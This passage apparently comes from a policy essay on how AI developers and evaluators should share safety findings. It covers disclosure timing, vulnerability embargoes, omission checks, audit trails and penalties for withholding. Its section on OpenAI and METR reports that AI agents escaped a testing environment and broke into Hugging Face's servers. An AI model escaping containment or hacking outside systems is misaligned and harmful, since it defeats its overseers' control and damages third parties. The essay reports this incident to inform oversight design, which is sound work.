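Information can also do harm if it arrives before people have made an agreement. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) showed that cautious traders might pay an outsider who knows the future to keep quiet until they have traded.

An example from Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) shows why. Two parties face two equally likely futures. In one the first party has 100 units and the second has 25, and in the other the amounts are reversed. Each values what it has at the square root of the amount, so losing a unit hurts more when it has little. Without an agreement, each expects

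0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √25 = 7.5

If they agree to split the total of 125 equally, each is sure of 62.5 units, worth √62.5 ≈ 7.91. If someone announces which future is coming before they sign, the lucky party no longer has any reason to share. They then make no agreement, and the value each could expect before the announcement falls back to 7.5. A guaranteed 56.25 units would be worth the same, so each would give up as much as 6.25 units to delay the announcement until they have signed.

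The announcement is useless here because nobody can act on it except by refusing to share. Hirshleifer accepted that public information has value when it leads people to produce something different. Suppose that an early announcement lets the unlucky party save some of its resources, at no cost, and end up with 36 units instead of 25:

| Order of events | Value each party expects |
|---|---|
| No agreement and no early news | 7.50 |
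| Agreement, no early news | 7.91 |
| News first, so no agreement | 8.00 |
| Agreement first, then news | 8.25 |

Institutions that plan to insure each other should sign the agreement before anyone reveals which of them is at greater risk. For example, two developers might promise to lend each other staff and computing power if either has a model stolen. They should sign before a third party publishes scores that show whose security is weaker. If they haven't signed and the news is urgent, the third party should publish anyway, since a warning that prevents enough damage is worth more than the lost insurance.

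### Agreements that have to come early

Forethought, a research organisation, applies the same reasoning to much larger bargains. Suppose the US and China each see a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Suppose also that each side values every hundredfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000. Each side would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each 5,000.

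The possible gain shrinks as one side pulls ahead:

| Chance that the leading side wins | Smallest total both would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,984 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,121 | 879 |

Both sides prefer an equal split to the gamble as long as each side's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent. Waiting reduces the gain from a deal on average, even when the odds are uneven, because news that makes the odds more uneven reduces the gain by more than equally large news in the other direction increases it. Once one side is certain to win, it has nothing to gain from a deal.

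The case for waiting is that people may sign away things they don't yet understand. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A deal may also be hard to enforce, since a country that could win everything by breaking it might not care about its reputation. The calculation also assumes that both sides agree on the odds and would learn nothing by waiting that might improve the terms.

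Several safeguards could limit the damage from a bad deal. The parties could cap the share of future resources that anyone may commit, perhaps at 10 per cent, or agree to cancel the deal if a trusted arbiter later finds that it was unwise given what they knew at the time. They could also limit the deal to the next 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know what the continent's resources would be worth. But a fixed term lets whichever side is stronger at renewal demand more, so both may race to gain the advantage before then. Forethought favours allowing some early deals and considers resource-sharing between major powers the most promising kind, but also the hardest to achieve.

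An agreement between A and B to share safety findings is a much smaller commitment of the same kind, and they would find it easier to make before their tests than after. If the terms turn out badly, they can change them for future findings, so the case for waiting is much weaker. They should sign early and include a date for review.

### The five choices in a disclosure rule

A disclosure rule has to specify what is shared, in how much detail, with whom, when, and whether recipients may pass it on. Settling these points in advance also keeps people from reading too much into silence, the way the attacker did.

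*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) offers a starting point for deciding what to disclose. It covers what the British and American testing institutes should tell the international network of such institutes. Its two tests for any information that would be useful to share are whether it could contain a company's secrets, and whether a leak could make AI more capable or endanger national security. If the answer to both is no, the institutes should share the information by default. If the answer to either is yes, they should keep it from the network for now. They should decide everything else case by case.

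| Decision | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing standards, testing software, definitions of an incident, lessons about running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Early research, risk forecasts, detailed test methods, test results once the model is public |
| Withhold from the network, perhaps share with one trusted ally | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model parameters, detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies |

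The same test result moves from the bottom row to the middle one when the developer releases the model. This protects the developer, but it means that most institutes learn of a danger too late to influence the release. Thurnherr recognises that the categories are broad and that a less detailed version of a sensitive report might be safe to share. The full report of A's finding belongs in the bottom row, but a short summary could move up.

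Some content helps defenders without helping attackers. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game with four equally likely situations, two that only the defender can exploit and two that only the attacker can. The defender averages 0.5 whether everything or nothing is revealed, but 0.75 when only the two situations that favour the defender are revealed. Similarly, C could publish instructions for blocking an attack without explaining how to carry it out.

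*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes four levels of public detail about an outside evaluation: nothing, a statement that it took place, a summary and a full report. At all four levels, the developer sees the private findings first. A contract may let the developer block the findings but still require publication of the evaluation's purpose and dates. A and its evaluator should choose the level before the tests begin. If they publish full reports only when the results are good, readers will take a bare statement as a sign that the results were bad.

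Who should receive information depends on who can act on it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that whoever discovers a dangerous capability report it to a coordinator, preferably in government. Before the public is told, the coordinator would pass serious reports to the agencies and companies able to respond. In the paper's hypothetical example, a developer reports halfway through training that its model can carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The US cybersecurity agency confirms the result, and officials use the model to find and repair weaknesses. A hostile state builds a similar model a year later but achieves little with it.

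The proposal also explains why people might not report. Companies fear leaks, and a tester may break the law by confirming that a model can reveal nuclear secrets. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) would also send reports to other developers and have independent experts advise them and the government. *FLARE-AI* (2026) points out that AI flaws often affect several models or providers at once, so the list of recipients can grow quickly.

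Reports can start early and become more detailed. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, suggested that developers report on a model's abilities and computing needs before and during training, and before and after release. The first report would ideally arrive a month before training. They also wanted officials to give assurances about how they would use the reports, so that developers wouldn't avoid tests that might reveal risks.

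Shared information should have a label showing who else may receive it, and the label should stay attached when the information is passed on. Mulani and Whittlestone point to the Traffic Light Protocol, which cybersecurity teams already use. Red information is for the named recipients only, amber is for people in their organisations and clients who need it, green is for the wider professional community, and clear is for anyone. The label should also restrict how recipients use the information, because they could profit from it without passing it on. Hirshleifer observed that the inventor of the cotton gin could have profited by betting on the price of cotton and land. Similarly, someone who hears early about a serious software flaw could bet against the maker's shares.

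### The rule applied to A's finding

A's finding includes both a set of flaws in common software and the fact that its model can find more. Repairs make the flaws safe to publish but do much less to make it safe to disclose the model's ability. The table uses the timetable in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which applies to flaws reported from 1 January 2027 and replaces a 90-day deadline.

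| Recipient | What A discloses | When | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of the affected software | Full details of their own flaws, with suggested repairs | At once | Only to people working on the repair |
| Tester C | Test records and access to the model | At once | With A's consent, or to stop an attack in progress |
| Other institutions, including B | Type of danger, severity and protective steps, without A's name, scores or methods | In C's next regular bulletin | Within their own organisations |
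| The public | A notice of each flaw | On repair, or after 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others | Unrestricted |
| The public | Technical details of each flaw | About 30 days after the repair | Unrestricted |

If a maker repairs a serious flaw on day 20, the public notice appears that day and the technical details on about day 50. A maker that is progressing may get 14 more days, which delays the notice until day 44 at the latest. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days. If a maker hasn't replied after 15 days, an outside coordinator contacts it.

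The bulletin leaves out A's name to avoid alerting B. In the example at the start, a warning from A raised B's estimate that A was advanced from 40 to 67 per cent. Suppose C instead reports that one of four similar developers has found a danger, and B knows that all four report everything they find. There is a one-in-four chance that A is the finder. If it isn't, its lack of a finding lowers the estimate to 25 per cent. Altogether B's estimate comes to

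0.25 × 67 + 0.75 × 25 ≈ 35 per cent

This won't work if everyone knows that only A could have made the finding, or if B speeds up whenever anybody might be ahead. But it keeps most of the benefits of the confidential channel in Ding's model and still warns B of the danger.

Telling the right people doesn't ensure that they act. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629 (about one in eight). Some reports were probably too recent for a repair, but volunteers who maintain software can't fix thousands of flaws in a month. The policy therefore commits the company to agree on a manageable pace with any project before sending it a large batch of reports. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) cites studies showing why C should keep separate records of whether a maker received a report,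 accepted it and repaired the flaw.

A long embargo could be just as risky, because attackers with good models may find the same flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions under which secrecy protects users: attackers don't already know of the flaw, makers can repair it before others rediscover it, and users can install the repair before attackers use it to work out the flaw. AI weakens all three. Working out a flaw from its repair used to take attackers days or weeks and can now take hours.

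The second part of the finding is the model's ability to discover flaws, and A should share this by giving access to the model itself in stages. Landolt and colleagues found that giving a model to attackers and defenders at the same time may not help defenders, who must build, test and distribute a repair while attackers need only one working attack. Giving it to defenders first allows them time to make repairs. Mozilla, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair 271 flaws in Firefox before any public release. Landolt and colleagues' calculations use a panel of language models to estimate the model's abilities, so they are a weak guide to how many weeks the head start should last. A could set the length by watching how fast software makers repair the most serious flaws. It should leave the training method out of the timetable, since no repair will make that safe to publish.

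## Check for omissions and keep the exchange going

The timetable for A's finding starts only when A tells someone about it. Once C has the test records, it can repeat the tests and catch a false statement, but if A never mentions the finding, C has nothing to repeat. A report can therefore be accurate but badly incomplete, so checking for omissions is a separate task from checking accuracy.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared medical journals with the files of the US drug regulator, which held 74 trials. In the journals, 94 per cent of the trials looked favourable to the drug, but the regulator had judged only 51 per cent of its 74 favourable. Of the trials it had not judged favourable, 22 never appeared in a journal, and 11 appeared in a form that made them look like successes. A reader who checked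 every published trial for errors might have caught some of those 11 but would have had no way to notice that the other 22 were missing.

### When silence gives the bad news away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that someone who can prove good news cannot hide bad news by keeping quiet. Suppose C knows that every developer has a verifiable safety score, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. If nobody published, C would assume an average of 50, so every developer above 50 would publish. C would then assume an average of 25 for the rest, so those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until every developer with a score above 0 had published.

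The argument fails if C doesn't know who has a score. Ronald Dye worked out the consequences in 1985. Suppose 25 developers in 100 have never run the test, and C can't tell which. In equilibrium, the other 75 publish scores above 33 and hide the rest:

- The 25 untested developers would average 50 if they ran the test.
- The 25 developers with hidden scores average about 17.
- C's best guess for a silent developer is halfway between, about 33, so a developer with a lower score gains by hiding among the untested.

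Even a little doubt about whether a developer has run the test lets developers with low scores hide them by staying silent. If 99 developers in 100 have run it, those with scores below about 9 can still do this.

C can remove most of this doubt without seeing any results if developers register each evaluation before they run it, listing the model, the test and the date. Leading medical journals have required similar registration for clinical trials since 2005. If a developer then reported nothing about a registered test, C would suspect a bad result. A could still run an unregistered test or avoid testing, so C also needs a list of compulsory tests and some way to inspect the company.

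C should also record when an expected result has not arrived. An entry marked "registered in March, no result received" is harder to overlook than a blank. In an experiment published in 2021, Jin, Luca and Martin found that people guessed too generously about information that someone had chosen to withhold, even though they knew the other person had it.

### An evaluator that sees more than it may publish

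METR's assessment of Anthropic shows what an outsider with internal access can find. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside the company and conducted about fifteen interviews. They estimated that progress had about doubled in speed, but a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

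The public record shows this less clearly because it leaves out unreleased models, so its trend would be misleading even if every published score were accurate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration on Anthropic's benchmark index from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

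To avoid speeding up its rivals, Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were also commercially sensitive. METR could say which findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. Other evaluators should insist on the right to do the same.

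Even this much access left room for omissions. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had reached no conclusion on that question, so the change isn't evidence of anything bad, but outsiders know about it only because METR told them. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, a form of dependence that banning fees doesn't remove.

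An evaluator may also have a narrower task than readers assume. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February report, notes that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence and that METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. C should use the contract to ask the evaluator whether it saw anything that is not in the report but would change a reader's view of the conclusion.

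Someone other than the evaluator could also read the hidden evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, and that it is working with evaluators besides METR. A second team with the same access could test METR's judgement without publishing the evidence. Mowshowitz backs a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. That would give the evidence to people who can act on it, but it would also create more copies that could leak.

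### The dispute over contact with METR at OpenAI

Much of what an evaluator learns comes from conversations with staff, so staff must know what they are allowed to say. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) alleged in a letter to OpenAI that the company might have limited the independent audit, although it had given information to METR and Redwood Research.

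About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR.

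Korbak says the company told him, orally, not in writing, that the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. They write that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with outsiders. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the company to remove that access. By their account, she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported this within minutes. They deny leaking to the press and fear that their dismissals will make colleagues afraid to speak.

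Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because neither the alleged violations nor the messages to METR are public. Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reason to control which secrets outsiders learn, and an investigation into an unprecedented incident will soon raise questions that its rules don't cover.

Whoever is right, if employees believe they could lose their jobs for a frank answer, future evaluators will hear less and won't know what they have missed. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In an exchange, A and its evaluator should agree before the work starts which subjects employees may discuss without permission and who will decide doubtful cases within a day. The evaluator should choose whom it interviews, and should be free to disclose that a contact has been removed from the work.

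### Proof that a computation took place

Some checks rely less on trust in people. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposes audit trails, which record the important steps in building and using a system, and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. An audit trail can be hard to alter when each entry contains a short digital fingerprint of the one before and A sends the latest fingerprint to C every week. If A later changes or deletes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match.

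This proves that A has not rewritten its log. It doesn't prove that A logged everything, so C needs an independent total to compare with the log. Yonadav Shavit proposed one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to show how it produced those snapshots. Inspectors can repeat parts of the run to check.
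3. Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can assemble a large number of unmonitored chips.

Inspectors can check a random sample instead of everything. If 1 per cent of a data centre's work is missing from the log, a random sample of 100 snapshots has a 63 per cent chance of including some of the missing work, and a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance.

The method works much better for large training runs than for small tests. A data centre running 10,000 chips all month supplies 7.2 million chip-hours. A test that finds a dangerous capability might use 100 chip-hours, or one part in 72,000, and inspectors would almost certainly miss it. A could also run the test on rented chips elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes combining security features in chips and separate monitoring devices with human sources such as whistleblower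 programmes. When the paper appeared, much of the equipment had yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat.

### The same raw data for everyone

Institutions can avoid relying on anyone's summary if they all have a right to the same measurements. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 321 monitoring stations, which detect vibrations in the ground and sea, very low sounds in the air, and airborne radioactive particles. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, and every member state is entitled to the raw data and the centre's analysis. Each state draws its own conclusions, so the centre accuses nobody. When North Korea tested a weapon in February 2013, members received a first automatic estimate of the test's time, place and size in little more than an hour.

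The network's weakness is that it relies on members to send the data. In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian naval test site near Nyonoksa, several Russian stations that sample the air stopped transmitting. Because the treaty has not entered into force, sending data is voluntary and members cannot demand an inspection on the ground. At least two of the stations later resumed and supplied the missing readings. The network also has trouble detecting very small explosions, so it could not settle an American allegation in 2019 that Russia was probably conducting some. But every member could see that the stations had stopped transmitting, while an omission from a written national report would have been harder to notice.

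The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, let members fly unarmed aircraft with agreed cameras over one another's territory. Officials from the country being photographed travelled on board, and any member could obtain copies of the pictures. This gave countries without spy satellites images that they and their neighbours could discuss openly.

The Open Skies Treaty's problems were political. Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near two breakaway regions of Georgia, and the US responded with limits of its own, then left in November 2020. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass pictures to Washington. It did not get the assurance it wanted and left in December 2021. This disagreement over sharing the pictures helped drive out a member that all the others wanted to observe.

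For AI, members could automatically receive one another's registered test dates, pass and fail counts, and records of when monitoring was switched off. A feed that stops would be a warning in itself. Raw evidence of how to carry out an attack should not go to everyone, so equal access can't replace an evaluator inside the company. An evaluator is also more likely to notice missing information that nobody thought to list. Shared data mainly helps the smaller members, which would otherwise have to rely on whichever large member they trusted most.

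### What a penalty has to outweigh

These checks will sometimes fail, so the penalty for withholding has to make up for the cases that nobody detects. Suppose A gains 10 by withholding a finding and C detects this one time in five. If A keeps the gain even when caught, withholding doesn't pay only if

0.2 × penalty > 10

so the penalty must exceed 50. A second check that also works one time in five, and whose failures are unrelated, raises the chance of detection to 36 per cent and lowers the required penalty to about 28.

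Real penalties may be far too small. California's law allows at most $1 million per violation. If one in five violations is detected, that fine deters only withholding that is worth less than $200,000 to the developer. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion, which at the same detection rate could deter withholding worth up to €300 million.

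High penalties also hurt developers who make honest mistakes. If C wrongly penalises an honest developer 2 per cent of the time, the penalty has to exceed 10 / (0.20 − 0.02), or about 56, and an honest A loses more than 1 on average. Improving detection is usually better than raising the penalty further, particularly when an auditor can't tell a hidden finding from one that A never noticed.

### What keeps members in

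In a voluntary exchange, the main penalty is exclusion. Suppose sharing is worth 1 to A in every period, while withholding brings 3 once, after which the others exclude A and it gets nothing more. If A values each period at a fraction d of the one before, staying is worth

1 + d + d² + … = 1 / (1 − d)

This is at least 3 when d is at least two thirds. A less patient member will take the 3 and leave.

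Slow detection makes the condition stricter. If A can withhold for n periods before anyone notices, and gains 3 in each, dⁿ must be at least two thirds, so for three periods d must be at least 0.87. Checking for omissions therefore also helps keep the exchange going.

A growing lead weakens A's reason to stay because the others have less to teach it, and what it withholds may be worth more. If each period of sharing is worth s and a single defection is worth T, d must be at least 1 − s/T:

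| A's position | Value of sharing, per period | Gain from one defection | Lowest d at which A stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the others | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Ahead | 0.75 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Further ahead | 0.5 | 4 | 0.88 |
| Far ahead | 0.25 | 5 | 0.95 |

If A's d is 0.8, A will stay in the exchange while its lead is modest and defect once the lead is larger. The other members can foresee this and may start withholding information before A does, which makes sharing worth even less to A. An exchange that passes the growth test for leads avoids this because A's lead stops growing.

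Members can also take a deposit from everyone at the start, when nobody knows who will lead, because a member that is already far ahead may refuse to pay one. In the third row, where A is far ahead, staying is worth 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 to A if d is 0.8, so the threat of losing a deposit of at least 1.5 would keep A from taking the 4.

Exclusion does not have to be permanent. At a d of 0.9, a member that loses three periods of sharing gives up about 2.4, which is more than the extra 2 it gains by withholding once. A temporary suspension also does less damage if the accusation is wrong. It should cover joint research and early access to results but not urgent warnings, because cutting A off from news of a dangerous flaw would also endanger A's users.

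### Warning signs and what to do about them

**Reports arrive late.** C should compare how long A takes to report serious findings and routine ones. If A sends routine results after five days and serious ones on the last day allowed, the cause is probably not a shortage of staff. C can ask for a two-line notice within 24 hours and the details later, and can count repeated delays as withholding.

**Summaries are identical.** A may have copied last quarter's text, or two members may have relied on the same test. Until it knows more, C should treat matching summaries as one piece of evidence. It should also pick a random entry from the test register itself and ask for the full record.

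**Redactions come without an explanation.** A should give each one a category, a reason, a review date and a statement of whether the conclusion depends on it. If A won't do this, C should let a second evaluator read the redacted passage, and until then should give the conclusion only as much weight as the visible evidence supports.

**Some members only receive.** A country with no testing institute may have little to send beyond incident reports, though it still needs warnings. But if a developer has registered twenty evaluations and reported none, C should suspend the developer's access to the others' research until the results arrive.
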